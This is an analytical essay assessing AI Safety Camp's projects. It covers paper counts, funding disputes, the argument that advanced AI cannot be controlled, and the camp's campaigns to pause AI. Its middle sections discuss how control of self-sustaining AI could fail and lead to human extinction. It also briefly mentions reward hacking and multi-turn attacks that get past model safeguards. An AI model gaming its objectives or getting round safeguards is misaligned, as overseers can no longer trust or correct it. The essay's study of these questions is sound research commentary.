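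Ariel Gil, who works at the lab, wrote in January 2025 that without the camp, Gil would probably have started full-time work in the field at least a year later, and that the EU standards then close to completion "would be a lot weaker". In Gil's view, volunteers at the camp can start on neglected problems that funders might not yet support. Some projects will fail, but those with good early results can get funding more easily.

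If Gil is right about the standards, this may be the most valuable project to come out of the camp, since a single standard can affect every company that sells a certain kind of AI system in Europe. But the only evidence here is Gil's own estimate, on a fundraising page for the camp. A better test would be to compare drafts of the standards from before and after the lab's contributions, and to ask other members of the drafting committees which changes they would have made anyway.

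### Projects that are harder to test

Autostructures, in the 10th edition, was much further from ordinary research. Sahil led it with Murray Buchanan and a team about three times the usual size. Researchers normally share their ideas as fixed definitions or mathematical models. The team thought that risks such as deception and the pursuit of power are too varied to share that way. It wanted people to share informal ideas instead, and have AI turn them into whatever formal model each reader needs.

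The team first designed interfaces on this principle, then applied it to causal loop diagrams, which show how parts of a system strengthen or weaken each other. One group used AI to extract a researcher's ideas from conversations, and another used it to combine models from different fields. A third made tools for adapting a model to its context, and a fourth planned a wiki that would explain the same work differently to each reader.

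These groups gave presentations, and the project continued in the 11th edition. But the team's summary doesn't include any test that the tools could have failed. Such a test could compare researchers who used the tools with researchers who just talked, to see which group understood each other's models better or found more mistakes. Without a test like this, the main reason to continue is enthusiasm for the idea.

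For the 11th edition, Groundless (2025), the group behind Autostructures, advertised Autostructures alongside two related projects. One, Sahil's AI 2037, was about the claim that AI systems will struggle to stay coherent. Participants were to make specific bets and forecasts and collect evidence for and against the claim. It is easier to judge than the idea behind Autostructures, because even someone baffled by the underlying philosophy can check whether the forecasts came true.

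Masaharu Mizumoto's team in the 10th edition wanted to build an "ideally virtuous" AI. Developers often try to make a model safe by giving it rules. Mizumoto's team thought a model with a good character would be harder to manipulate, because it would keep that character even while pretending to be a villain.

The team of eight wrote more than 1,000 moral dilemmas, collected people's judgements of how virtuous different choices would be, and reported surprisingly high agreement. It also asked language models to rate examples of reward hacking, in which an AI games the measure of its success instead of doing the task. The models generally rated these examples lower for virtue than for moral correctness.

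The team took this result as evidence that virtue is the better standard for training, but it shows only that models treat the two concepts differently. A harsher judgement is not necessarily more accurate, and agreement about which choice is virtuous does not by itself make an AI safe. Testing the team's claim would require training one model on judgements of virtue and another on judgements of correctness, then trying to make both misbehave. By the end of the project, the team had not finished labelling its data or built a prototype, but it planned to do both and to publish at least three papers.

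### Dead ends

Mayer's attempt to design intelligence by hand, in the 10th edition, probably came closest to producing nothing. According to the proposal, success would "likely save the world". The team of three reported "conceptual and theoretical progress" on modelling simple environments but did not say what it had found. Theoretical work can take a long time to produce results, and three people working part-time for three months could not have finished such a task. But readers can't tell from this summary whether the approach is any more promising than before.

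Chris Leong's project in the same edition failed in a more useful way. Leong proposed to train AI advisers to imitate people the team considered wise. By the end, Leong had decided that imitation was too narrow a focus and that building a wider field of research on wise AI advisers would be better. On the camp's fundraising page, Leong credited the team with ideas and reading that led to this change, and the weekly meetings with keeping the work going.

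Leong nevertheless wanted the camp to filter projects more. Leong argued that beginners would develop a better sense of what makes research useful if every project had to have a strong theory of impact, and that researchers with that sense are much more valuable than those without it. Linsefors answered that theory of impact was already one of the main criteria. They may have meant different things, since the camp asks whether a plan makes sense under the lead's assumptions, and a plan can pass that test without being strong.

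Six of the 32 projects that AI Safety Camp advertised for its 10th edition do not appear among the results it later published, conventional projects among them. Jan Batzner's plan for better tests of sycophancy, one of the camp's most mainstream projects, is missing, as is Rosati's plan to extend representation noising to AI agents that learn from rewards. Some of the six may never have found a team, and others may have published their results elsewhere.

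These gaps weaken the case for trying everything. A failed project is useful to other researchers only if they can find out what the team tried and why it did not work. A page from each team on what went wrong would take little time to write compared with the 700 hours a typical team puts in, and might save someone else from repeating the mistake.

### The dispute over papers

In January 2024, Kwa counted the papers that AI Safety Camp listed as coming from its projects. Only two were from after 2021, one in what Kwa called a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kwa thought this was a poor rate for a camp whose last completed edition had 52 participants, especially since the teams from 2022 and 2023 had already had time to publish.

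Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in 2022 and later joined the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that the list had only eight papers going back to 2018, so there was little sign of a decline. The figures support this, since the list averages 1.5 papers a year for the four years to 2021 and one a year for 2022 and 2023, and one more paper in the later period would have made the rates equal. However, later editions were larger, so the number of papers per participant probably did fall. Even if the yearly rate was steady, it could have been low throughout.

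Papers can also take years to appear. One team from the first camp, in early 2018, studied how AI agents learn when their environment can predict what they will do, and NeurIPS published its paper in 2021. A team from the 2021 edition showed that an AI agent can stay competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Its paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, another leading conference. Kwa presumably counted it as a 2021 paper because the team first released it that year. Because of these delays, a count of papers from the 11th edition would mean little so soon after it ended in April 2026.

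Linsefors's more basic objection was that most of the camp's value comes from what participants learn. The list left out everything they later published elsewhere, and Linsefors gave Marius Hobbhahn's papers as an example. Hobbhahn accepted that the camp's projects were probably of lower quality than those at MATS, but pointed out that its participants were more junior and it cost far less to run. Bushnaq saw a good chance of never having become an AI safety researcher without the camp, and thought the number of papers was a poor measure of research organisations in general.

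Hobbhahn and Bushnaq both went on to careers in AI safety, so they are the people most likely to think well of the camp, and Bushnaq had just given it €5,000. Their experience shows that the camp can work very well for some people, but not how often it does. Kwa suggested adding up the value of all the research that recent participants went on to do, and Linsefors agreed that this was reasonable, though a lot of work. Someone would still have to estimate how much of that research the participants would have done without the camp.

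Ellen said the organisers did not aim for prestigious venues, and that a fair count should include posts on research forums, bringing the total to about 50. Kwa answered that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clear and good enough to build on. This check matters most for newcomers with unusual ideas, who have no reputation or established method to give readers another reason to trust them.

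Kwa assessed one of these posts, by a team from the 8th edition, about soft optimisation. This is the idea that an AI should not pursue its objective to the limit, because people rarely specify objectives perfectly. Kwa judged the post slightly worse than one of Kwa's own that had taken nine weeks and was not quite good enough to publish. Kwa estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on its post. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 and said that much of that time went on learning the subject.

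Soft optimisation did better in the 10th edition, when Benjamin Kolb's team tested a form of it called quantilisation. The AI picks at random from the best few options that a trusted reference policy might choose, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. In both of the team's test settings, this worked better than the usual method, which penalises an AI for straying too far from the reference policy. Two settings are not many, but researchers had discussed quantilisation for years and rarely tested it.

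Since Kwa's comment, two projects from the camp's 9th edition have led to the kind of paper Kwa was looking for. The work on representation noising appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, and the work on bilinear networks appeared at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2025. The 9th edition had 130 participants, so this is one paper at a top conference for every 65 people. Kwa had found none from the 52 people in the previous edition. However, both papers had substantial help from outside the camp, and anyone who dismissed publication counts in 2024 would be inconsistent to celebrate them when they improve.

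Neither paper depended on a strange premise. Most of the camp's other recent technical work is more conventional still. Teams from the 10th edition studied how language models use punctuation, whether they plan ahead when writing code, and how attackers can get past their safeguards over several turns of conversation. Abram Demski's project on trust and self-modification is an exception, because two team members co-authored a theoretical paper.

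Peer review may partly explain this pattern. Reviewers can check an experiment on a language model quickly, but they need longer to assess a new way of thinking about AI and are more likely to reject its starting point. Counting papers therefore tends to understate what the camp's strangest projects have achieved. Those projects can still provide other evidence, such as a forecast that comes true or a tool that outside researchers choose to use.

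## The claim that advanced AI cannot be controlled

Ellen's project in the 10th edition of AI Safety Camp, on the thesis that advanced AI cannot be controlled, tests the camp's standards more than any other project. Ellen already believed the thesis, and several AI safety researchers had dismissed the argument behind it. But if the thesis is right, many of the camp's technical projects have an impossible goal.

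The argument comes from Forrest Landry, a philosopher and former Pentagon engineer whom Ellen calls a mentor. Ellen explained it in *The Control Problem* (2023) for readers who don't know Landry's work. With Ellen's help, Petillo broke it into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024). Petillo aimed to show that the argument is plausible, and took no position on whether it is true.

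The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that researchers in his field normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown that people could control a highly capable AI even in principle. Ellen noted that the funder Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into research that assumes a solution exists, and suggested spending a few million on the opposite possibility. These are good reasons to study the question, but they are little evidence that control is impossible, since engineers also achieved powered flight before anyone had proved it possible.

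### What the claim covers

In *The Control Problem*, Ellen defines AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery", which is narrower than the usual definition. The term refers to a system of artificial parts that learns, acts in the physical world, and can maintain and replace all its parts without human help. A fully automated economy would qualify if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories, but a chatbot does not, because people build and repair the computers it runs on. Evidence about today's chatbots can therefore do little to confirm or refute the thesis.

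Ellen also sets a low bar for safety. The AI does not have to share human values, as long as its existence doesn't make the Earth unlivable for people over the long term. In practice, Ellen takes "long term" to mean decades to centuries.

Ellen makes two claims about such a system. "Uncontainability" means that nobody could guarantee that the chance of AGI killing everyone will stay below a reasonable limit. "Convergence" means that this chance gets closer to certainty the longer AGI exists. Ellen thinks uncontainability alone is reason enough never to build AGI.

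A calculation with invented numbers shows how much uncontainability and convergence differ. Suppose AGI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each century. The total risk passes 50% after about 69 centuries and keeps rising towards 100%. But if the chance starts at 1% and halves every century, because the system gets better at avoiding disasters, the total never exceeds 2%. If nobody could tell which case was real, AGI would be uncontainable. Proving convergence requires showing that the risk doesn't fall fast enough to keep the total low.

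Academic work on the limits of control often supports a weaker conclusion than either claim. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of AGI, defined as predicting everything the AI does and having it meet every safety requirement, is unattainable. Someone could accept this and still expect AGI to be safe enough to live with.

### The argument step by step

Landry's argument starts from the fact that physical parts wear out. To last, machinery has to make its own replacements, which means running mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. Ellen therefore treats AGI as a changing population of parts and programs rather than a single mind with fixed goals.

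This population keeps changing as it learns new code, alters its hardware and connects old parts in new ways. Some changes will have unplanned side effects. Petillo argues that even a superintelligence could not foresee them all, because its sensors take in limited and noisy information and any model of the world is simpler than the world.

Some of the side effects will happen to help the parts that cause them. For example, a program that manages a data centre might order slightly more servers than it needs because of a quirk in what it has learned. If other programs copy its settings, the quirk spreads, even though nobody gave any of them the goal of expanding. Over many rounds of replacement, parts and programs that promote their own survival and growth become more common than those that only do their jobs.

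Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material the machinery is made of. It differs from the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, which is that an AI with almost any goal would plan to acquire resources because they would help it reach that goal. Substrate-needs convergence requires no such plan, because the parts that spread are the ones that remain, as in biological evolution.

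The next step in the argument is that machines and people need different conditions. Ellen's example in *The Control Problem* is that factories melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C and chips run best in extreme cold, while human bodies need roughly room temperature. Ellen warns that this example is partly misleading because a machine can easily measure and control local temperature. The larger worry is the countless other conditions that would suit machines but that no sensor tracks.

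Landry estimates that this process would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons why it would be much faster than biological evolution, including that software spreads quickly, machines could build new hardware in days or months, and AGI could reuse code people have already written. But Ellen gives no calculation for the 500-year estimate. Roman Yen's summary of Landry's work, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, says that any use of AGI would eventually end all carbon-based life.

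To prevent this, the machinery would have to control its own effects. Ellen divides control into five tasks: detecting events, modelling them, simulating their consequences, comparing the results with a standard of safety, and correcting any problems. Each task misses some harmful effects, and the losses compound. If each task handled 99% of harmful effects, all five together would handle about 95%.

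Correction can also make the remaining problems harder to find. If a control system removes every harmful variant it can detect, only those it can't detect survive, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Ellen is right to raise this problem, and it applies to AI systems much simpler than the machinery in Landry's argument.

Imperfect control can still be enough. If a harmful variant grows by 10% a year, a control system that removes slightly more than 9% of the copies each year will stop it from spreading. If the system never detects the variant, a single copy becomes about 13,800 in a century. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a variant can stay hidden while it becomes common enough to change the planet. One that altered the air or the climate would get easier to notice as it spread, though by then it might be hard to remove.

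According to Petillo, the argument depends on the claim that an AGI could keep its original goals only with more control than any system could ever have. Petillo says proving this is beyond the scope of the post and offers two comparisons instead. The random movements of molecules in a container of gas average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies in space orbit each other, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially, so long-range predictions fail. Petillo thinks control is much harder if the world behaves more like the three bodies.

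However, a system that is hard to predict is not always hard to control. Spacecraft travel among many bodies that pull on each other, and they reach their targets because engineers keep measuring and correcting their course. Frequent corrections reduce the need for long-range predictions, but they work only if the controller measures the right things and can act in time. Landry and Ellen doubt that advanced AI's controllers could meet these conditions, but chaos alone doesn't show that they couldn't.

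Readers of Petillo's post agreed that this was the main point in dispute. When one asked for a link to the proof, a proponent replied without linking to one, saying that the argument took time and patience to convey. In the proponent's experience, people usually failed to follow it if they spent less than a fifth as much time as the explainer spent on them.

### The hashiness model

Landry developed a simpler version of the argument, called the "hashiness model", over five conversations with Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The name comes from hash functions, which computers use to scramble data. Changing one letter of the input to a good hash function changes the output completely, so the only practical way to learn the output is to run the function.

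Ellen's project plan, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), includes Sandberg's outline of a mathematical version. It represents the AGI and the control system meant to keep it aligned as simple functions of zeros and ones. Each function has a complexity, roughly the size of the circuit that computes it, and a hashiness, which is how thoroughly it mixes information. The problem is to work out when the control system can find tests that keep the AGI's output within the desired range.

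A simple example is a hypothetical AGI with 20 switches, each either on or off. The switches have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings, and half of these are dangerous. If the first switch alone determines whether a setting is dangerous, a controller has to check only that switch. If the danger depends on all 20 switches and no short rule identifies the dangerous settings, the controller may need a list of about a million settings. With 40 switches, the list would have about 1.1 trillion entries.

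A model like this could show how much control is possible at each level of hashiness, but someone would have to measure or estimate separately how hashy the effects of a real AGI would be. Engineers might be able to reduce that hashiness by designing the system to be predictable.

Ellen gave a shorter version of the argument on the camp's fundraising page in January 2025. Ellen wrote that more intelligence requires more parts to process information, and that the number of ways these parts can interact with each other and their surroundings grows faster than the number of parts. On this view, an AI cannot gain enough control by becoming more intelligent, because that also adds to what it has to control.

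The number of pairs in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 parts have 45 pairs and 100 parts have 4,950, or 110 times as many. Suppose each part can monitor ten pairs. Ten parts can then monitor all 45 of their pairs, but 100 parts can monitor only 1,000 of their 4,950, or about 20%. Those 100 parts can also form 161,700 groups of three.

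### What the count leaves out

The count assumes that any part can affect any other, but engineers try hard to prevent this by dividing a system into modules that interact only through a few known channels. Suppose ten parts form a module, ten modules form a larger unit, and so on, and each module or unit interacts with the others at its level through a single channel. With 100 parts, there are 45 pairs of parts inside each of the ten modules and 45 pairs of modules, for a total of 495.

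| Parts | Pairs if any two parts can interact | Pairs in a modular design | Pairs the parts can monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 100 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 | 10,000 |

In the modular design, the number of pairs grows at almost the same rate as the number of parts, so the parts can monitor every pair at any size. Whether control keeps up with growth therefore depends on the design, not just the number of parts.

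Error correction can also make a large system more reliable than a small one. Suppose each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the system fails if any part does. A system of 100 parts then has about a 9.5% chance of failing that year, and a system of ten parts has about a 1% chance. If each of the 100 parts is replaced with three copies that decide by majority vote, a trio fails only when at least two of its copies fail. If the copies fail independently, each trio has about a 3 in 1,000,000 chance of failing that year, and the larger system's chance of failing drops to about 0.03%.

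Proponents of the thesis can reasonably answer each of these points. Modules can affect each other outside their intended channels, for example by heating the same room or polluting the same river. Ellen argues in *The Control Problem* that AGI could not control most of the physical effects of its own parts.

In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a proponent accepted that backups work well in aircraft, but pointed out that aircraft software is not constantly changing. It is less clear that backups would work in a system that keeps learning new code and altering its hardware. Copies that learn from the same data may share the same mistake. If a shared flaw disabled all three copies of a part once in 10,000 years, the system of 100 parts would have about a 1% chance of failing each year, and adding more copies would not help.

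Another proponent used Boeing as an example of control failing where nobody thought to look. One of its aircraft lost a door in flight, even though the company had tightened its procedures after two fatal crashes. This shows that serious mistakes get past careful organisations, but not that such mistakes build up until every aircraft crashes, which would be closer to what the convergence claim requires.

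Ellen gave a better answer in an exchange on LessWrong. A critic had pointed out that failures in automated chip factories don't accumulate until all the workers are dead, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that the factories also depend on people, so a factory that harmed too many of the workers, suppliers and builders it relies on could not keep running. AGI as Ellen defines it would not need people, so only its own control systems would restrain it.

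Petillo makes the same point about the natural environment, which people have a reason to protect because they would die without it. This part of the argument doesn't depend on control being impossible. Even if an AGI could in principle protect people forever, it would be dangerous to build one that could survive without them unless its designers had made sure it would protect them.

### Could a capable AI control its own evolution?

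Lucius Bushnaq debated the thesis with Ellen and Landry during the camp's 2022 edition. As Ellen later described it, Bushnaq thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control any effects of its actions that evolution could select for. People already limit the evolution of software in simple ways, such as by comparing each copy of a program with the original and deleting copies that differ. A superintelligence could presumably do this much better.

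Perfect copying would not be enough, though, because according to the argument, new code that the machinery learns is also a source of variation. An AGI could keep its goals and safety checks fixed while other parts learn, and test new code before using it. Ellen would answer that even fixed checks can't show in advance what new code will do in the world. The two sides then disagree about how thorough the tests would have to be, which neither has shown how to calculate.

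A commenter on another copy of Ellen's essay argued that an aligned AI would understand the danger and use its power to prevent it. Before acting in the world, it could design a successor with such good error correction that corruption would practically never occur. If it couldn't find a safe design, it would shut itself down. Ellen replied that it takes more than one piece of code to monitor all the physical effects of a single piece, so adding monitors also adds things to monitor. This is true if a monitor has to track every effect, but a control system might need to track only the effects that matter for human survival, just as a smoke alarm protects a building without tracking the movement of the air.

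Other critics have questioned whether the conclusion follows even if control is limited. One reader of *The Control Problem* found the ecological argument valuable but called it a plausible scenario, not a proof. The reader wrote that machines could expand into the rest of the solar system and might come to live in symbiosis with biological life. Ellen answered that the reader was thinking about what machines would decide to do, whereas the argument concerns side effects that no machine plans or tracks. This reply addresses the idea that machines would choose to leave the Earth alone, but it doesn't rule out symbiosis, which can evolve without being planned.

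In the LessWrong discussion *Designing for Perpetual Control*, one writer observed that humanity also keeps learning and has to control itself, so the same logic should apply to it. Petillo's point about dependence partly answers this, because people need the living world and AGI would not. But if the danger comes from that difference, a general limit on control cannot fully explain it.

### The dispute over "crankery"

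Some researchers rejected Landry's work without going through the argument in detail. In the January 2024 discussion of AI Safety Camp's funding, Thomas Kwa was 90% sure that Landry's writing was "obvious crankery" and asked why Ellen kept sharing it. Kwa noted that one post had a score of −46 from readers' votes, and quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who had written that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery".

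Kwa worried that Ellen, who selects research projects, might be unable to tell crankery from good research, but said this was not an attack on Ellen's character. Bushnaq agreed that Ellen had been posting "cranky technical stuff" in 2022, but was not too worried and said the camp had still been fantastic that year. Some potential donors later cited Ellen's views as a reason not to support the camp.

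Ellen called Christiano's remark somewhat hyperbolic and thought Kwa was relying on prestige and the opinions of others. Ellen then offered social proof in return, noting that Landry had received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on AI risk, and that Sandberg had discussed the argument with Landry for six hours. The grant and the discussion suggest that some serious people thought the argument worth examining. They are weak evidence that it is correct, because a funder may support work on a question without accepting the proposed answer.

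Critics had good reasons to be wary of how Landry presented the work. Landry had written the reasoning in a private mixture of computer programs and precise but unusual language. A critic on LessWrong complained that Landry's 517-page book on metaphysics used words such as "proof" and "theorem" in nonstandard senses. In an introduction to a conversation with Landry, Ellen recalled also being put off at first by the ambiguous prose and finding that some of the answers sounded like "word salad". After many months of questions, Ellen came to think the definitions made sense.

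Few researchers will spend months on a stranger's argument. Ellen pointed out that Kurt Gödel's proof of the limits of formal mathematics also required unfamiliar methods, and that physicists needed decades to test a result by John Bell. But Gödel and Bell published mathematics that others could check line by line. Nobody could check Landry's argument that way until someone put it into a standard form, so it was up to its supporters to do that.

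Ellen accepted part of the criticism in the same January 2024 discussion, saying that some of the posts were not polished enough and guided readers poorly through the reasoning. Ellen also said it would have been better to wait until there was one explanation that people nearby did not find extremely unintuitive. An explanation Ellen published later in 2023 was received better, with 47 upvotes, though votes are a weaker measure of whether a post is right.

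A year later, Bushnaq wrote on the camp's fundraising page that Ellen had engaged energetically and in good faith, but that neither Bushnaq nor Quintin Pope, another researcher, had been able to get their objections across. Bushnaq still liked and respected Ellen, but did not find Landry's arguments at all convincing and thought the word "crank" was roughly apt. Ellen was disappointed, and recalled continuing to investigate Bushnaq's objections after Bushnaq left the debate.

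This exchange supports Kwa's worry about Ellen's judgement on this subject. It is weaker evidence about Ellen's judgement of other projects, since Linsefors would not have rejected any that Ellen had accepted by then.

### What the project delivered

According to Ellen's project plan for the 10th edition, researchers had found dozens of limits to control, but nobody had yet written a mathematical theorem proving that AGI was uncontainable. The team had two SFF grants, but the plan did not give their amounts. It is unclear whether they included the $170,000 Ellen had mentioned a year earlier.

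In three months, the team planned to draft at least one paper by April 2025 that would define the terms, express the hashiness model mathematically and present any proof it had found. A successful proof would have covered only uncontainability. Ellen left for later work the claim that AGI would converge on extinction.

Ellen asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model accurately. Conveying it to Sandberg had taken eight hours of conversation, and critics who rushed would probably attack something Landry had not argued. Ellen was open about asking for trust "without being able to provide good evidence for this up-front". It is sensible to understand an argument before criticising it, but newcomers would have had to rely on Ellen and Landry to tell them when they understood this one, and both already believed its conclusion. Sandberg's role was therefore important,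 because the plan asked Sandberg to help identify methods of proof and to check the mathematics.

Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu joined the team, with Landry as supervisor and Sandberg as research lead. Their published summary was much more modest than the plan. It called the project a "first, exploratory step" towards finding out what determines how hard an AI agent is to control, and how quickly the resources needed to control it grow. The team asked whether these resources would grow in proportion to the size of the problem, grow exponentially, or jump at some threshold. The summary did not give an answer or announce a proof.

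Work continued after the camp. The reading list for HΩ's *Limits to Control Workshop*, which Ellen and Veron helped organise, included a "forthcoming" paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron. The workshop's announcement also listed a session by Veron on toy models and a talk by Sandberg on theoretical limits to control, subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" When Ellen edited *Limits to Control*, a LessWrong page describing the field, in July 2025, it still listed impossibility theorems among the things researchers aimed to discover. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the paper or a proof.

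The camp nevertheless helped to make the argument somewhat easier to check. Before the project, a sceptic had to study Landry's private notation or argue about evolution in general terms. Veron and Kocoglu asked how the resources needed for control grow, and some possible answers would count against the thesis. For example, if those resources grew only in proportion to the size of the system, a larger AI could supply them. But the team has not published its model, so outsiders can't check it.

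The critic on LessWrong who complained about Landry's terminology had also read the research proposal, and expected the team to prove something like Rice's theorem. That theorem, from computer science, implies that no single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing. Programmers can still prove that a particular program never will, especially if they write it with that proof in mind. Similarly, a theorem that nobody can control every possible AGI would leave open whether someone could build one that they can control.

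At this stage, a short paper would be more useful than another attempt at the full proof. The paper would contain the team's definitions, the code for its toy models and one result about how control scales. Mathematicians could check it without reading Landry's philosophy, and engineers could ask whether real systems meet its assumptions. The camp could have followed its own advice on ambitious projects and made such a paper the goal from the start.

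## The projects that campaign to pause or stop AI

AI Safety Camp says it advertised 19 Stop/Pause AI projects from its 9th edition to its 11th, though it counts broadly. About half were research on how to campaign or on what rules AI companies should follow, and only two were mainly about recruiting or organising people. The most thorough result so far is a review of whether voters can sway their legislators by contacting them. The other teams with published results mostly described their work rather than its effects.

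### Why the camp started the group

Before the camp had such a group, Ellen looked for donors to pay for lawsuits against AI companies. In a 2023 discussion on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Ellen argued that people in AI safety had given the leading companies money, recruits and ideas in the hope of guiding them, but had failed to prevent a race. Ellen said lawsuits over pirated data or the misuse of models would focus on specific harms instead of ideological differences. One commenter was unconvinced and would rather have paid Ellen to lead a protest march.

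A project to support such lawsuits was among the first four in the camp's group for pausing or stopping AI, which opened with the 9th edition. In their funding appeal at the time, the organisers described the camp as the first to host a special area for work on pausing AI. They hoped to expand it to 15 projects in the next edition if they had the money, but advertised only five.

Ellen set out the reasons for the group in a 2024 post, ahead of the 10th edition. If a company can't design an AI product that doesn't harm its current users, Ellen wrote, there is no sound reason to believe a much larger version will be safe. Ellen also thinks companies use safety researchers to make products look safe, while the researchers play what Ellen called "a losing game", chasing models that are already in use and growing more complex.

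It makes sense to trust a company less with large risks if it ignores small ones, though the two failures can have different causes. A company could pay every artist whose work it used and still lose control of a powerful system. The claim about safety researchers is harder to judge because it depends on companies' motives. One test would be how often companies delay or change a release because of what their safety researchers find.

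This view makes Ellen wary of some of the camp's technical work. In January 2025, Ellen told potential donors that projects that assume large models are easy to make safe could support "safety-washing", in which companies avoid accountability by making dangerous systems look safe. Some former participants had gone to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which Ellen gave as a reason not to donate to the camp.

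People can join a Stop/Pause project without agreeing with all of this. In a comment under AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal, Ellen said the group was open to anyone who held at least one of three views, all of which Ellen holds: that researchers are not on track to control AGI safely, that nobody could ever control it well enough, or that companies are causing growing harm by expanding their use of AI.

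Linsefors supports the group because researchers need more time, even if alignment is possible. Ellen made the same argument to a donor who was inclined to think it would be better to have AGI sooner. How much a pause would help depends on what researchers could do during it. Suppose they have a 5% chance each year of working out how to align AGI, and companies will build it in five years. The researchers have about a 23% chance of finishing in time, and a five-year pause would raise this to about 40%. But if their yearly chance fell to 2% during the pause because they had no newer models to experiment on, the total would be about 30%.

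If alignment is impossible, a temporary pause would only delay the danger. Linsefors and Ellen can therefore support the same project now, even if they later disagree about when a pause should end.

Ellen's 2024 post also named possible allies: artists and privacy advocates who object to the free use of personal data, workers who object to shoddy automation, consumer groups worried about unsafe products, and people who live near polluting data centres. Together they far outnumber the people who work on AI safety, but many would settle for less than a pause. A writer might drop a lawsuit once a company pays for a licence, and a town might accept a data centre that runs on clean power. The company could agree to both and still train a larger model. These allies help the pause movement most when meeting their demands would slow the company down, as a court order to stop using certain data might.

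### From four projects to ten

The 9th edition's four projects had little in common. One was meant to set limits for large AI models similar to the "operational design domains" of self-driving cars, which are the conditions in which engineers expect a system to work safely, such as daylight or dry roads. Another, Luddite Pro, was to produce material about AI that would spread on social media, rank well in search engines and lead to group action.

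Ellen led the legal project, which sought lawyers to send copyright takedown requests and do early research for a lawsuit in the EU. It also needed programmers to build a tool that artists and writers could use to check whether an AI dataset contained their work. In the fourth project, Tristan Williams's team studied whether campaigns to get voters to contact the US Congress work.

For the 10th edition, the camp listed the course on AI and the law and two projects for PauseAI, one on growth and one on lobbying and talking to the public. It also listed two projects that still needed a lead when applications opened. One was to write a proposal for a global pause on training runs larger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and find the points in the chip supply chain where governments could enforce the pause. The other was a video campaign for Stop AI.

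The 11th edition of AI Safety Camp likely had ten such projects, which the camp's project page listed under two headings. "Let's not build what we can't control" covered a YouTube channel, a circle of writers critical of AI companies, the effort to unite campaign groups and the model of routes to a treaty. The fifth project, which the camp had also advertised in November 2025, was to recruit organisers for Stop AI.

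The other heading was "Let's enable wiser stakeholder decision-making around AI infrastructure and use". Its five projects covered the psychological risks of chatbots, consumer pressure on AI companies, public messages about AI, markets in permits for training runs, and shared tools for governing AI agents. None of these required a team to campaign for a pause.

Ten projects in the 11th edition is still the better figure to compare with the previous year's five, because those five included a law course and a policy paper on computing power, which would probably have come under the 11th edition's heading about decision-making. Counted this way, the group grew from 14% of the projects advertised in the 9th edition to 16% in the 10th and 37% in the 11th. The five projects under the heading about uncontrollable AI made up 19% of the 11th edition's projects, so the large increase came mostly from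 work on policy and on how companies and the public use AI.

### What the teams do

Sorting all 19 projects by their main planned activity shows how few of them were campaigns in the ordinary sense:

| Main activity | 9th | 10th | 11th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how to campaign | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Research on rules, technical limits or harms | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Writing, videos or teaching | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
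| Recruiting people or building alliances | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Legal or consumer pressure on companies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 |

Some projects could go in more than one row. The growth strategy for PauseAI counts here as research, although its purpose was to bring in more volunteers, donors and protesters. The consumer project was to start by rating AI companies on scorecards, which is also a kind of research. The Stop AI video campaign also involved recruiting, because its ads were to invite viewers to a regular call where they could sign up for protests.

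Even so, at least ten of the 19 teams set out to produce a report, a model or a design, which outsiders could check much as they could the camp's other research. The table also shows that the camp had no projects mainly about recruiting or alliances until the 11th edition, when it advertised two.

Research on campaigning suits the camp better than campaigning itself. A team can read past studies and interview experts in 14 weeks, but a movement needs years to gain members and change a law. The research can also be useful even if it shows that a tactic doesn't work, because a clear negative result would save activists time.

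### Do messages from voters change votes?

Williams's project produced the group's most detailed public result. *Talking to Congress* (Williams, 2024) concluded that contacting a legislator is quick and easy and can influence policy if done well. The team had spent about 50 hours on research, held ten discussions with current and former congressional staff, and spoken to many organisations working on AI policy.

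The best evidence came from two experiments by other researchers. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about a particular bill and which would not. The two groups should therefore have been similar in other ways, so a difference in their votes is probably an effect of the calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party, their gender or how competitive their district was.

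Williams reported this as a 12% increase, which could mean a relative increase of 12% or an increase of 12 percentage points. If half of the other legislators supported the bill, support among those who got calls would be 56% in the first case and 62% in the second.

Michigan has only 148 state legislators. If researchers split them into two equal groups and compared their votes on an evenly contested bill, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. Accounting for party and other known influences on votes can reduce this, but one study of this size still gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

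The other experiment, in New Hampshire, used emails. According to Williams, it found a 20% increase in support for two requests, first to keep a bill alive and then to pass it.

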